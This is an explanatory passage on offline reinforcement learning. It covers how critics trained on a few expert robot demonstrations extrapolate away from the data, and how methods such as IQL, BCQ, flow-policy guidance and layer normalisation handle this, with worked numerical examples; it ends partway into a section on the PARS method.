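# Critics learned from a few expert demonstrations, and whether their gradients help away from the data

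## A critic, a few expert demonstrations and another policy's proposals

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards, a critic is a learned function that scores a situation, or an action taken in it, by the success expected to follow. A separate function, the policy, produces the actions. Researchers usually train the two in alternation, and Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the instability of reinforcement learning to that coupling. They instead train the policy by plain imitation, train the critic separately, and combine the two only when the robot acts. The critic's scores are then used to pick among the policy's proposed actions or to shift them.

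This arrangement is harder to get right when data are scarce. Demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task, take human time to produce, and a team may have only a handful, all showing the task going well. A critic trained on them has data on only a narrow range of states and actions (its support), but it has to score actions from a policy other than the expert.

Suppose a robot arm has to hang a mug on a hook. A person successfully steers the arm through the task ten times while a computer records the sensor readings and commands. Engineers use these recordings to train a policy, which proposes commands, and a critic, which scores them. When the arm runs by itself and its gripper drifts two centimetres to the left of any position in the recordings, the policy still proposes a command and the critic still scores it. This section is about whether that score is meaningful.

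### Returns, values and the loss that trains a critic

The state s consists of the arm's joint angles and the positions of the gripper and the mug at one moment. The action a is the command sent at that moment, for example seven numbers that move the hand and open or close the gripper. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action the arm receives a reward r, which in this example is 1 at the moment the mug hangs on the hook and 0 at every other step.

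The return is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones shrunk by a discount γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a success fifty steps away is worth about 0.61 and a success a hundred steps away about 0.37, so a faster route scores higher. Other reward conventions do the same. Luo, Xu and Ma (2019), in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, give a reward of −1 for every step until the goal, so the total is the negative of the number of steps.

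Critics usually estimate one of two averages of the return, which Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, define in the standard way. The state value V(s) is the average return from state s when the policy π acts from there on. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return when the arm first takes action a, whatever π would have done, and π acts afterwards. One step of bookkeeping connects them, with s′ for the next state:

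Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · average of V(s′)

The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Both Q and V are defined for a particular policy. A mug held one centimetre from the hook has a high value if the expert continues from there and a lower value if a clumsy policy does. A critic that is exactly right about the expert can therefore misjudge how well the policy controlling the arm will do.

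A critic rarely learns from whole returns. The temporal-difference loss compares its estimate at one step with a slightly better informed estimate one step later. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, write it as the average, over recorded steps (s, a, s′), of

( r(s, a) + γ · maxₐ′ Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

where Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the same network. The maximum runs over every possible next action a′, including actions that nobody recorded. There the critic is guessing, and the maximum tends to pick out its most flattering guesses; the error in such guesses goes by the name of extrapolation error. Putting the next recorded action in place of the maximum removes the guessing. The critic then learns the average value of the behaviour in the data, and Kostrikov and colleagues found this too weak on tasks where the policy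 has to join good pieces of several mediocre runs.

### Implicit Q-learning

Their own method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), has become a standard form of in-sample learning, which means training a critic with only the actions present in the dataset. It estimates something close to the maximum without searching for it. One network, V, fits the scores of the recorded actions under a lopsided squared error, the expectile loss:

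L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q̄(s, a) − V(s)

Here 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 the loss is ordinary squared error, up to a constant, and V settles at the mean score. At τ = 0.9 a recorded action that scores above V counts nine times as much as one that scores equally far below it, so V moves up towards the scores of the better actions. If a state has two equally common actions in the data, with scores 0 and 1, V settles at τ. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the score of the best recorded action.

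A second network, Q, fits r(s, a) + γV(s′) by ordinary squared error. This averages over the possible outcomes of each action, so the lopsided loss applies only to the choice of action. An expectile taken directly over next-step outcomes would make a poor action look good if it once happened to end well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes more generally that a policy can improve on its data without explicitly maximising over unsupported actions.

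When the data are ten successful demonstrations in a continuous state space, each recorded state occurs once, with one action, so the upper expectile of its scores is just that action's score. The parameter τ can then matter only through the network's smoothing across neighbouring states. The dataset is also much smaller than usual. Ten recordings of 200 steps contain 2,000 transitions, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained most of their IQL critics on simulated datasets of 100 million. IQL avoids unrecorded actions only while training the critic, which still has to score such actions when another policy proposes them.

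### Why the proposals leave the expert's data

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations, uses supervised learning to adjust π and raise the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs. This objective covers only states the expert visited. But the policy's actions affect its next state, so a small error in one command changes the input for the next command.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic estimate of how mistakes compound. A policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes in a run of T steps. Each step carries a chance ε of a first mistake, after which the policy may be in unfamiliar territory and err at every remaining step, up to T of them. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes, which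 guarantees nothing because the run has only 100 steps. If mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, the expected number would be one. Ross and colleagues reduce the growth to roughly linear in T on many problems by letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the states it reached, and retraining. This requires an expert who can label new states, so it isn't possible with only ten old recordings.

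The theoretical error bounds are worse for robots. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the quadratic bound assumes the learner can match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is feasible when choosing among a few buttons but not when producing a real-valued command. They construct problems in which the physical system damps out disturbances and the expert is smooth and deterministic, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task. The result covers every algorithm that learns from the expert's runs alone, including those that train a critic, so fitting a critic to the same ten recordings does not by itself solve the problem.

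The theorem has exceptions, and most current practice falls under them. Two exceptions are demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's path and policies of a less simple form. Many robot policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions produced and executed as one unit. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, cloning with a squared-error loss drifted badly, a policy that generates actions from noise did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions did better still. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that injecting noise into the expert's actions during recording can supply the missing corrections without querying the expert again. How much of the benefit of chunks comes from slower error growth is still open to debate. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning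 Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) matched the performance of chunked policies by predicting single actions from older observations, on a suite of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each.

Luo and colleagues observe that the states an expert can reach often form a thin subset of all states, and that the expert's behaviour outside this subset is not uniquely defined, because any behaviour there would leave the demonstrations unchanged. The expert's value function is not uniquely defined there either. If drift leads to a state two centimetres to the left of the recordings, a critic that estimates the expert's value there has no single correct value to match. The proposal policy's value at that point is well defined, but the recordings provide no evidence about it.

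Proposals can also differ from the expert's actions before any drift occurs. Lazzati and colleagues describe generalist policies, now common, which are trained on large collections of human demonstrations across many tasks. They test one that was trained further on their benchmark. Such a policy might propose gripping the mug by its rim because other operators did so, even though all ten local recordings show a grip on the handle. The rim grip may work well, but the critic has no example of it, successful or failed.

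### From noise to an action

Many current policies are flow policies, which turn random noise into an action by following a learned velocity field. Nahim and colleagues explain that when some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that outputs a single bell curve over actions tends towards the average and steers into the obstacle, whereas a flow policy can keep both routes. This flexibility makes flow policies appealing, but Lazzati and colleagues caution that diffusion policies, close relatives that remove noise in a similar series of steps, rarely show markedly separate modes in practice.

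Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, give the simplest recipe. To produce an action in state s:

1. Draw a vector x of random numbers with as many entries as the action has.
2. Feed s, x and a clock time t, which starts at 0, to a network v. Its output is a velocity, that is, a direction and speed for x.
3. Move x a short way along that velocity: with M steps in all, replace x by x + v/M and advance the clock by 1/M.
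4. Repeat until the clock reaches 1, and execute x as the action.

v is trained without running this loop. Each training example combines a recorded action x₁, fresh noise x₀ and a random time t into the mixture (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and v is trained to output x₁ − x₀ at that mixture. If the noise is −0.4, the recorded command 0.6 and the time 0.5, the mixture is 0.1 and the target is 1.0. Many different pairs of noise and action can produce the same mixture, so v learns the average direction, and following those averages from fresh noise reproduces the distribution of recorded actions. For a given state, the resulting action depends only on the noise vector drawn.

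### Ranking, gradients and training

A critic can influence such a policy in three ways. One is best-of-N selection, which draws N actions from the proposal policy and executes the one with the highest Q(s, a). The critic only has to rank a few candidates correctly, and the executed action is always one that the policy itself proposed.

The action gradient ∇ₐQ(s, a) gives the rate at which the score rises as each number in the command increases. Software can move a finished action a few small steps along the gradient, or it can use guidance, which adds the gradient to each step by which a flow policy generates the action. Both uses require more of the critic. A chunk of five seven-number commands has 35 entries, and the gradient must be sensible for all of them, although ten demonstrations vary in only a few of those directions. A critic that scores only states can also supply an action gradient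 if a learned model predicts the state each action leads to, as in the method of Luo and colleagues.

Finally, the critic can train the policy. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) describe the two main methods. Weighted cloning imitates recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with their advantage, so it queries the critic only on the data. The other method changes the policy's parameters to raise Q at the policy's own output, with a cloning term to keep the policy near the recorded behaviour. This method uses the critic's gradient with respect to the action, at actions that may lie outside the data.

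None of these uses depends on the overall level of the critic's scores in a state. If the critic overrates every action in a state by the same amount, the ranking and the gradient don't change. Weighted cloning also subtracts V(s) before comparing scores.

### The tilted target distribution

A single formula connects the three uses. Let μ(a | s) be the old policy and suppose the aim is a new policy π with higher scores that stays close to μ. A common way to write this is to maximise, in each state,

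average of Q(s, a) under π − β · KL(π ‖ μ)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(a | s) − log μ(a | s) under π, and β > 0 sets the price of departing from μ. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, solve a problem of this form with a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a | s) to zero, under the condition that probabilities sum to one, gives Q(s, a) − β log(π/μ) = a constant that depends on the state alone. Rearranged:

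π(a | s) = μ(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

with Z(s) the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The new policy is the old one tilted towards high scores. With β = 0.05, an action that scores 0.1 above another gains a factor of e², about 7.4, in relative probability. A very large β returns the old policy and a very small one concentrates on the top-scoring action. (Conventions differ: Nahim and colleagues, like Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, multiply Q by β where Peng and colleagues divide.)

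The formula amplifies the critic's errors as much as real differences in value, so an error of 0.1 in Q also changes an action's weight by a factor of 7.4. An action with zero probability under the proposal policy μ keeps zero probability, so the new policy can only choose actions that μ could already choose. But if μ was learned from data other than the critic's demonstrations, it gives the rim grip plenty of probability, and whether the new policy favors that grip depends only on a critic score with no data behind it.

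Guidance follows from the same formula in two lines. Take logarithms:

log π(a | s) = log μ(a | s) + Q(s, a)/β − log Z(s)

Then differentiate with respect to the action. Z(s) does not contain a, so it drops out:

∇ₐ log π(a | s) = ∇ₐ log μ(a | s) + (1/β) ∇ₐQ(s, a)

The gradient of a log-probability is called the score of the distribution, and is unrelated to the critic's scores. The score of the new policy is the score of the old one plus the action gradient divided by β. A flow policy outputs a velocity v, which determines its score. For straight paths from Gaussian noise, *Posterior Flow Matching* (2026) derives that the score at a partly generated point x, at time t, equals (t·v − x)/(1 − t). A cloned flow policy can therefore be steered towards the tilted distribution without retraining. However, the sum is exact only for finished actions, and Lu and colleagues show that partly generated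 ones need a different term.

All of this assumes a usable Q, and a low training loss on the ten recordings does not establish one. If the expert always did the same thing in the same state, a critic could fit the recordings perfectly from the state alone and ignore the action. A critic can also rank actions well without having useful gradients, or the reverse. It may correctly score a handle grip above a rim grip while its gradient near the handle pushes the fingers off it, or its gradient may improve each grip locally while it still prefers the wrong one. The ranking and the gradient therefore need separate checks in every case. The first is whether the arm succeeds more often with the proposals the critic scores higher. The second is whether a small step along the gradient raises the chance of hanging the mug as well as the score.

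## Ordinary value learning on expert data alone

The most direct way to learn a critic from demonstrations is to run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on them without letting it act. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) did this with data from a simulated expert in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The policy failed to learn the task and the critic's scores diverged. The dataset held one million steps, 500 times as many as ten demonstrations of 200 steps, so a shortage of data cannot be the only cause.

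Their algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a common actor-critic method for continuous actions. Searching for the highest-scoring action is impractical when actions are continuous, so a policy network π, the actor, learns to output one. Two updates alternate:

- The critic moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ̄(s′, π(s′)) for each recorded step.
- The actor changes its parameters to raise Q(s, π(s)), which means following the critic's action gradient.

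Neither update checks whether π(s′) resembles any action in the data. This is less of a problem for an agent that acts for itself, because it eventually tries an overrated action, gets a poor result and lowers the score. An agent training on a fixed dataset can't try the action, so it doesn't get this correction.

### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues define extrapolation error as the error in value learning caused by a mismatch between the dataset and the states and actions the current policy would visit, and they name three sources of it.

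Absent data is the simplest source of error. If no recorded step lies near (s′, π(s′)), the critic's score there can be arbitrarily wrong. Model bias arises when the same action can have several outcomes, because the critic averages over the outcomes in the dataset, which may be unrepresentative. If the mug slips off the hook one time in five but the engineers keep only successful recordings, the critic learns that the final movement never fails. Training mismatch arises because the loss weights each situation by its frequency in the data, so the critic may fit poorly in the situations the new policy meets most often. Reweighting the loss helps only if the dataset contains those situations.

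For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of an altered problem, in which every unrecorded action ends the run immediately and gives a reward equal to the critic's initial score for it. Unrecorded actions therefore keep their initial scores. With neural networks, training on recorded actions also changes the scores of unrecorded ones.

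### How the error reaches recorded actions

Take the last three steps of one successful mug recording, with states s₁, s₂, s₃ and actions a₁, a₂, a₃. The reward of 1 arrives after a₃, and γ is 0.99. The correct scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 1. Now suppose that in s₃ the critic happens to give a score of 3 to some unrecorded action b, which would in fact drop the mug. Ordinary Q-learning proceeds as follows:

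1. The run ends after a₃, so the target for (s₃, a₃) is the reward alone. The critic correctly learns 1.
2. The target for (s₂, a₂) is 0.99 times the highest score in s₃. That score belongs to b, so the target is 2.97 when it should be 0.99.
3. The target for (s₁, a₁) is at least 0.99 × 2.97, or 2.94, when it should be 0.98.
4. No recorded step contains b in s₃, so no term in the loss lowers its score.

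The critic can now fit all three targets perfectly while assigning two of the three recorded actions three times their true value. The training loss does not reveal this error because the targets are wrong.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put this in one line. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the distance between the critic's score and the true optimal value after k rounds, and δₖ(s, a) the error made in fitting the latest target. Then

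ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · maxₐ′ average of ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Training reduces δ on recorded pairs only, yet the largest error anywhere in the next state can enter the bound for a recorded pair.

Small errors compound if they recur. Suppose that in every state some unrecorded action scores 5% above the recorded one. Each step back from the goal then multiplies the score by 0.99 × 1.05, so a recorded action 100 steps before success scores about 48, when the correct value is 0.37. In this example, the run at least ends with a reward, which gives the learner one value that doesn't depend on its other estimates. The walking and hopping tasks in the experiments have far fewer such endings, since Fujimoto and colleagues do not treat a time limit as an ending and a skilled walker seldom falls.

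Two feedback loops can worsen the overestimation. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, point out that neural networks are smooth, so raising a recorded action's score towards an inflated target can also raise the score of the unrecorded action that inflated the target. They prove that gradient descent can diverge in this way. In the other loop, the actor moves towards overrated actions, which then enter more of the targets.

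### The batch experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues ran their main tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, and repeated them on two other simulated walkers. In each test, they trained a new DDPG agent on stored data without letting it act, using five random seeds. Every 5,000 steps, they measured its average reward over ten trial runs. They also compared the critic's scores with the returns the policy obtained when run from stored states and actions.

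The three datasets differed in how they covered the possible actions:

- *Final buffer*: everything a DDPG agent experienced over one million steps of training, with heavy random noise added to its actions for variety.
- *Concurrent*: the growing record of an agent in training, with light noise. That agent and the passive one learned from the same data at the same time.
- *Imitation*: one million steps from fully trained agents. The researchers trained 15 and kept the best five as experts.

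In all three settings, the passive agent did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data. The result in the concurrent setting is the most surprising, because both agents used the same algorithm on the same data and the gap still appeared in every trial. The data included the consequences of the acting agent's mistaken preferences, but the passive agent had different ones, which it never tested.

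In the imitation setting, the agent soon chose actions the expert never took because the critic overestimated their value. The critic's estimates diverged rapidly and the agent failed to learn, even though every step in the training data showed competent behaviour.

Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a related algorithm, on varying amounts of expert data from a simulated running robot. Its returns were negative while its critic's scores were enormous and positive, and more data did not eliminate the mismatch. But ordinary actor-critic learning often did well on a million steps from a random policy, because a random policy tries everything and so leaves no action outside the data. Fujimoto and colleagues likewise found that DDPG could learn from only 5,000 random steps on two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm.

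Coverage therefore matters more than the number of steps, though having too little data still does harm. When Gulcehre and colleagues trained a standard Q-learning method on ever smaller fractions of a set of Atari game recordings, it overestimated values much more severely. They also compared methods on expert recordings from a three-dimensional game, where behaviour cloning beat every offline reinforcement learning method they tried. When they replaced a quarter of the expert's decisions with random ones, cloning got worse, while the value-based methods improved or stayed the same.

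### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is to keep the policy close to actions in the data. In a finite problem, this only requires changing the target to use the highest score among actions recorded in s′. If actions have predictable outcomes and the data consist of complete runs, the resulting policy is the best one that uses only recorded steps, and it does at least as well as the demonstrator from any recorded state.

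For ten robot demonstrations this guarantee is nearly empty. Each recorded state occurs only once, so a policy restricted to recorded steps can only replay one of the recordings. The practical algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), relaxes "recorded" to "similar to recorded". It chooses an action like this:

1. A generative model, trained to reproduce the dataset's actions, produces ten candidates for the current state. The model is a variational autoencoder, which turns random numbers into plausible actions.
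2. A perturbation network shifts each candidate by at most Φ in every dimension. It learns its shifts by following the critic's action gradient.
3. The critic scores the shifted candidates, and the robot executes the one with the highest score.

BCQ computes its training targets with the same procedure, so it queries the critic mostly near the data. It also trains two critics and weights the lower of their scores by 0.75 and the higher by 0.25, so a candidate scored at 0.5 and 0.9 counts as 0.6. Disagreement between the critics thus lowers the value of reaching an unfamiliar state.

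BCQ combines best-of-N selection with a gradient correction of size at most Φ. It reduces to cloning when N = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as N and Φ grow without limit.

BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-gathering policy in every experimental setting, and its value estimates stayed stable. The critic helped most clearly on 100,000 steps of corrupted expert data, in which the expert acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise the rest of the time. BCQ strongly outperformed this noisy expert. On the clean expert data, plain cloning did best.

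On expert data, raising Φ, which lets the action gradient change actions more, lowered performance and destabilised the values. Another test used ensembles of four and ten critics and trained a policy to choose actions on which they agreed. The values stayed stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ. Agreement among critics was a poor guide to which actions the data covered.

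*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested BCQ in a setting closer to the few-demonstration case. For each simulated task, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations, and the only reward was for completing the task. The machine-generated data came from a reinforcement learning agent at many stages of training, so they mix good and bad behaviour. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds.

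| Task | Data | Cloning | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | Human | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Move a can | Human | 95.3 | 88.7 |
| Fit a square nut on a rod | Human | 78.7 | 50.0 |
| Two-arm transport | Human | 17.3 | 7.3 |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | Human | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Lift a cube | Machine-generated | 65.3 | 91.3 |
| Move a can | Machine-generated | 64.7 | 75.3 |

BCQ did better than cloning on the mixed data and worse on all but the easiest human task. The comparison doesn't isolate the critic, because BCQ also uses a different model from the cloned policy to generate its candidate actions. The absence of failures in the human data doesn't fully explain the poor results either. On a can-moving dataset that paired a human success with a human failure from each starting position, BCQ reached 44.7% and cloning 64.0%.

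### Two critics with no training error

The divergence in the imitation experiment came from bad targets, but a critic can mislead even when every target is correct. Suppose that in some state all demonstrations take the action 0.5 and earn a return of 1. Any linear critic of the form

Q(a) = 1 + m(a − 0.5)

fits these data exactly, whatever its slope m. Take one critic with m = +2 and another with m = −2. Both have zero training error. If another policy proposes 0.8, the first critic scores it at 1.6, well above the expert's action, and its gradient pushes the proposal higher still. The second scores it at 0.4 and pushes it down. The recordings contain no evidence about which is right.

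Selecting among candidate actions with the critic works no better than following its gradient. Given candidates 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the first critic scores 0.8 highest and the second scores 0.3 highest, so neither selects 0.5, the action known to work. The second critic's negative slope moves 0.8 towards the expert's action but pushes 0.3 further away, so it isn't the cautious choice. To favour 0.5 from both sides, a critic needs a peak there, and the training loss doesn't require one.

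A million more recordings of the same action still wouldn't determine the slope m. Slight variation in the expert's actions would, but the slope may reflect differences between runs that the actions didn't cause. Suppose one run takes action 0.48 and returns 1.00, while another takes 0.52 and returns 0.98 because it started further from the hook. A critic that can't tell the two starting positions apart learns a slope of −0.5. A limit like BCQ's restricts how far the critic can move the action, and so how much harm it can do, but doesn't determine the direction. With Φ = 0.05, the first critic moves the expert's action to 0.55 and the second moves it to 0.45, and each predicts a gain of 0.1.

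For a policy that learns by following the gradient, this slope is what counts. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, prove the following bound for policies that output a single action per state:

error in the policy's update direction ≤ L/(1 − γ) · average size of ∇ₐ(true Q − learned Q)

where L limits how fast the policy's actions change with its parameters, and the average runs over the states the policy visits and its own actions there. The error in the critic's value does not appear in the bound. They therefore train the critic's gradient as well, by differentiating the temporal-difference error through a learned model that predicts the next state. On simulated walkers that could practise freely, this learned at least as fast as the standard methods. With expert recordings alone the predictive model would have the same gap as the critic, since it too has seen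 only one action in each state.

Practice does not guarantee a good gradient either. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, built a task with one state, actions from −1 to 1, and a reward only in a narrow band around 0.5. DDPG learned a critic with irregular bumps and noisy gradients. The true value is flat almost everywhere, so even an exact critic would have a gradient of zero at most actions and would not show which way the band lies.

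### In-sample targets

With in-sample learning, such as IQL, the target for (s₂, a₂) in the mug example becomes 0.99 times the score of a₃, which gives the correct value of 0.99. The false score of b can no longer affect the score of a₂ through the targets. On the Atari recordings, Gulcehre and colleagues trained a critic that used the next recorded action in each target, and it overestimated much less than Q-learning did at every dataset size.

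But b may still score 3, above the expert's action, when another policy proposes it in s₃. Gulcehre and colleagues acknowledge that even one greedy choice at deployment requires extrapolation. They add a penalty during training that ranks successful recorded actions above all others.

Fujimoto and colleagues give a small example in which in-sample targets produce correct values for the recorded actions but a bad policy. An agent alternates between two states. Action a₁ earns 1 in the first state, and every other choice earns 0. The expert correctly takes a₁ in the first state and a₀ in the second. The learner estimates an action's value from recorded uses of that action in similar states. Because the data contain only one use of each action, it gives each action the same value in both states. With γ = 0.99, it correctly learns 50.25 for a₁ in the first state and 49.75 for a₀ in the second.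 But it also assigns 50.25 to a₁ in the second state, so it always chooses a₁.

Weighted cloning avoids such choices, but the critic can add little when all the data come from an expert. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, trained IQL with weighted cloning on about 8.65 million steps from a path planner steering a simulated four-legged robot. IQL scored 63 on a weighted success rate across obstacle densities, against 79 for ordinary imitation. They caution that these baselines are not comparable systems, and the imitation score comes from a single seed.

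*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) trained critics on large standard datasets of mixed quality, using only recorded actions, including in the targets, and then searched for the action each critic scored highest. On a Hopper dataset, the recorded actions averaged 0.62 of the largest possible size, and the top-scoring actions averaged 0.95. On three other datasets, the recorded actions averaged 0.81 to 0.84 and the top-scoring ones 0.98 or 0.99. The critics' scores kept rising beyond the data, almost to the limit of what the robot could do.

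## What neural-network critics predict away from their data, and which way they slope

The two linear critics with slopes of +2 and −2 fitted the same recordings, so the recordings alone did not determine the slope. In a real critic, predictions away from the data depend on how the neural network is designed and trained. Researchers have found that these predictions can grow without limit, level off below a ceiling, or drift towards a constant, and the action gradient differs in each case.

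### Straight lines beyond the data

Most critics consist of layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output 0 otherwise. A critic with two such units might be

Q(a) = 3 · max(0, a − 0.4) − max(0, a − 0.6)

This score bends at 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6 both units are active, so the slope stays at 3 − 1 = 2. The score is 1.4 at a = 1 and 19.4 at a = 10.

A full-sized critic has many more bends, but *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) explains that it also becomes linear far enough out in any direction, because every unit there stays either on or off. The action gradient is then the same at every distant action along that direction. If the slope is upward, following it never leads to a peak, so the search stops only at the limit of what the robot can do.

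Beyond its data, the critic slopes in the same direction as it did at the data's edge. If the recorded actions vary and the better ones lie to one side, that direction carries some information about which actions are better. With ten nearly identical demonstrations, it may come mostly from the network's random starting weights.

Linear growth also helps explain why critics diverge during training, when raising a recorded action's score also raises the scores of unrecorded ones. Yue and colleagues measure this influence with the neural tangent kernel k(x, x′), the inner product of the score's gradients at x and x′ with respect to the network's weights. A small training step at x changes the score at x′ in proportion to k(x, x′).

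In a plain ReLU network, this influence grows with distance. Yue and colleagues mapped the kernel of a two-layer network around the point (0.1, 0.2). A change in the score there produced a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4).

Suppose a recorded action scores 1 below its target, and the target depends on the score of a distant action in the next state. A training step raises the recorded action's score by 0.10. If the distant action's score rises 4.5 times as much, or 0.45, the target rises by 0.99 × 0.45, which is also about 0.45. The gap has grown from 1 to about 1.35, so the next step is larger. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation.

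For a whole dataset, they put the errors of all recorded pairs into a vector u. One training step with a small learning rate η changes u into (I + ηA)u, where

A = γ · K(X\*, X) − K(X, X)

K(X, X) contains the kernel values between recorded pairs. K(X\*, X) contains the kernel values between the recorded pairs and the next states paired with their top-scoring actions. The largest eigenvalue of A is the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM). If it is positive, some combination of errors grows at every step and training diverges. In the example with one recorded action, if that action's kernel value with itself is 1, SEEM is 0.99 × 4.5 − 1, or about 3.5.

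The theory also predicts when a run will fail. Yue and colleagues tested this on 100 random state-action pairs for an agent that moves around a plane and never receives a reward, so every correct score is 0. The theory predicts that the inverse of the score will fall linearly during training for a two-layer network under plain gradient descent. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, the same step at which the network's outputs and weights stopped being valid numbers.

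The analysis assumes that the top-scoring actions have stopped changing. In runs on standard robot benchmarks, they did settle, at the edge of the action range. The analysis also leaves out the slowly updated copy of the critic that most algorithms use for their targets.

In-sample targets weaken this loop. If the next action comes from the recordings, X\* lies close to X, so A is roughly (γ − 1) · K(X, X), which has no positive eigenvalues. But the critic still slopes beyond the data, as the in-sample critics did in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*.

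### A ceiling on the score

Layer normalisation is a common way to stop the growth. For each input, it takes the numbers in a hidden layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, give a short proof that this limits the score. Let ψ be the normalised hidden layer, with d entries, and w the output weights, so that Q(s, a) = wᵀ relu(ψ). Then

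|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖relu(ψ)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ψ‖ = √d · ‖w‖

The first step holds because an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second holds because a ReLU only replaces negative entries with 0. The last holds because d numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 form a vector of length √d. (Ball and colleagues leave out this constant factor.) The score therefore stays below the ceiling for every action, however extreme.

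A score can stay below a ceiling and still slope the wrong way wherever the robot can act. Suppose the hidden layer holds the three numbers (a, 1, −1) and the critic outputs the first one. Without normalisation, the score of a positive action is simply a, with a slope of 1 everywhere. With normalisation it becomes

Q(a) = √2 · a / √(a² + 3)

This never exceeds 1.42, and at a = 10 its slope is only 0.004. But robot commands often run from −1 to 1, and at a = 1 the slope is still 0.53. Normalisation has flattened the critic outside that range, and the top-scoring action within it is a = 1 in both versions.

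Ball and colleagues illustrate the ceiling by training networks on points in a disc of radius 0.5, each labelled with its distance from the centre. Outside the disc, predictions grew without bound for a plain network but stayed bounded for a normalised one. Yue and colleagues prove that normalisation keeps the kernel below a constant at any distance, which weakens self-excitation during training.

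They also tested it with little data, keeping a random 1% of the steps in nine simulated walking datasets. Every method they tried diverged, including those designed to prevent divergence. One was conservative Q-learning, which lowers the scores of unrecorded actions. Adding layer normalisation to its critic raised its total over the nine tasks from 50 to 300 points, on a scale where an expert earns about 100 per task. With the same change, TD3+BC, an actor-critic method with a cloning term, rose from 70 to 228. Isolated steps are a harsher test than ten complete demonstrations, because in a complete run the next state usually has its own training target.

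Ball and colleagues tested a case closer to learning from a few demonstrations. Their algorithm, RLPD, draws half of each training batch from earlier data and half from the agent's own practice. They gave it 22 expert human demonstrations of tasks for a simulated hand, such as spinning a pen. It did better than earlier methods, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any task. The agent's own practice is an important part of this result.

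For critics that learn only from recordings, layer normalisation did little to shrink the top-scoring actions. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions*, these actions still averaged 0.94 to 0.99 of the largest possible size, which was almost the same as without layer normalisation and much larger than the recorded actions.

### Penalising actions the robot cannot take

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* aims to keep scores outside the range of the recorded actions below the best score inside it, rather than to recover the true trend beyond the data. Its method, PARS, makes two changes to TD3+BC.

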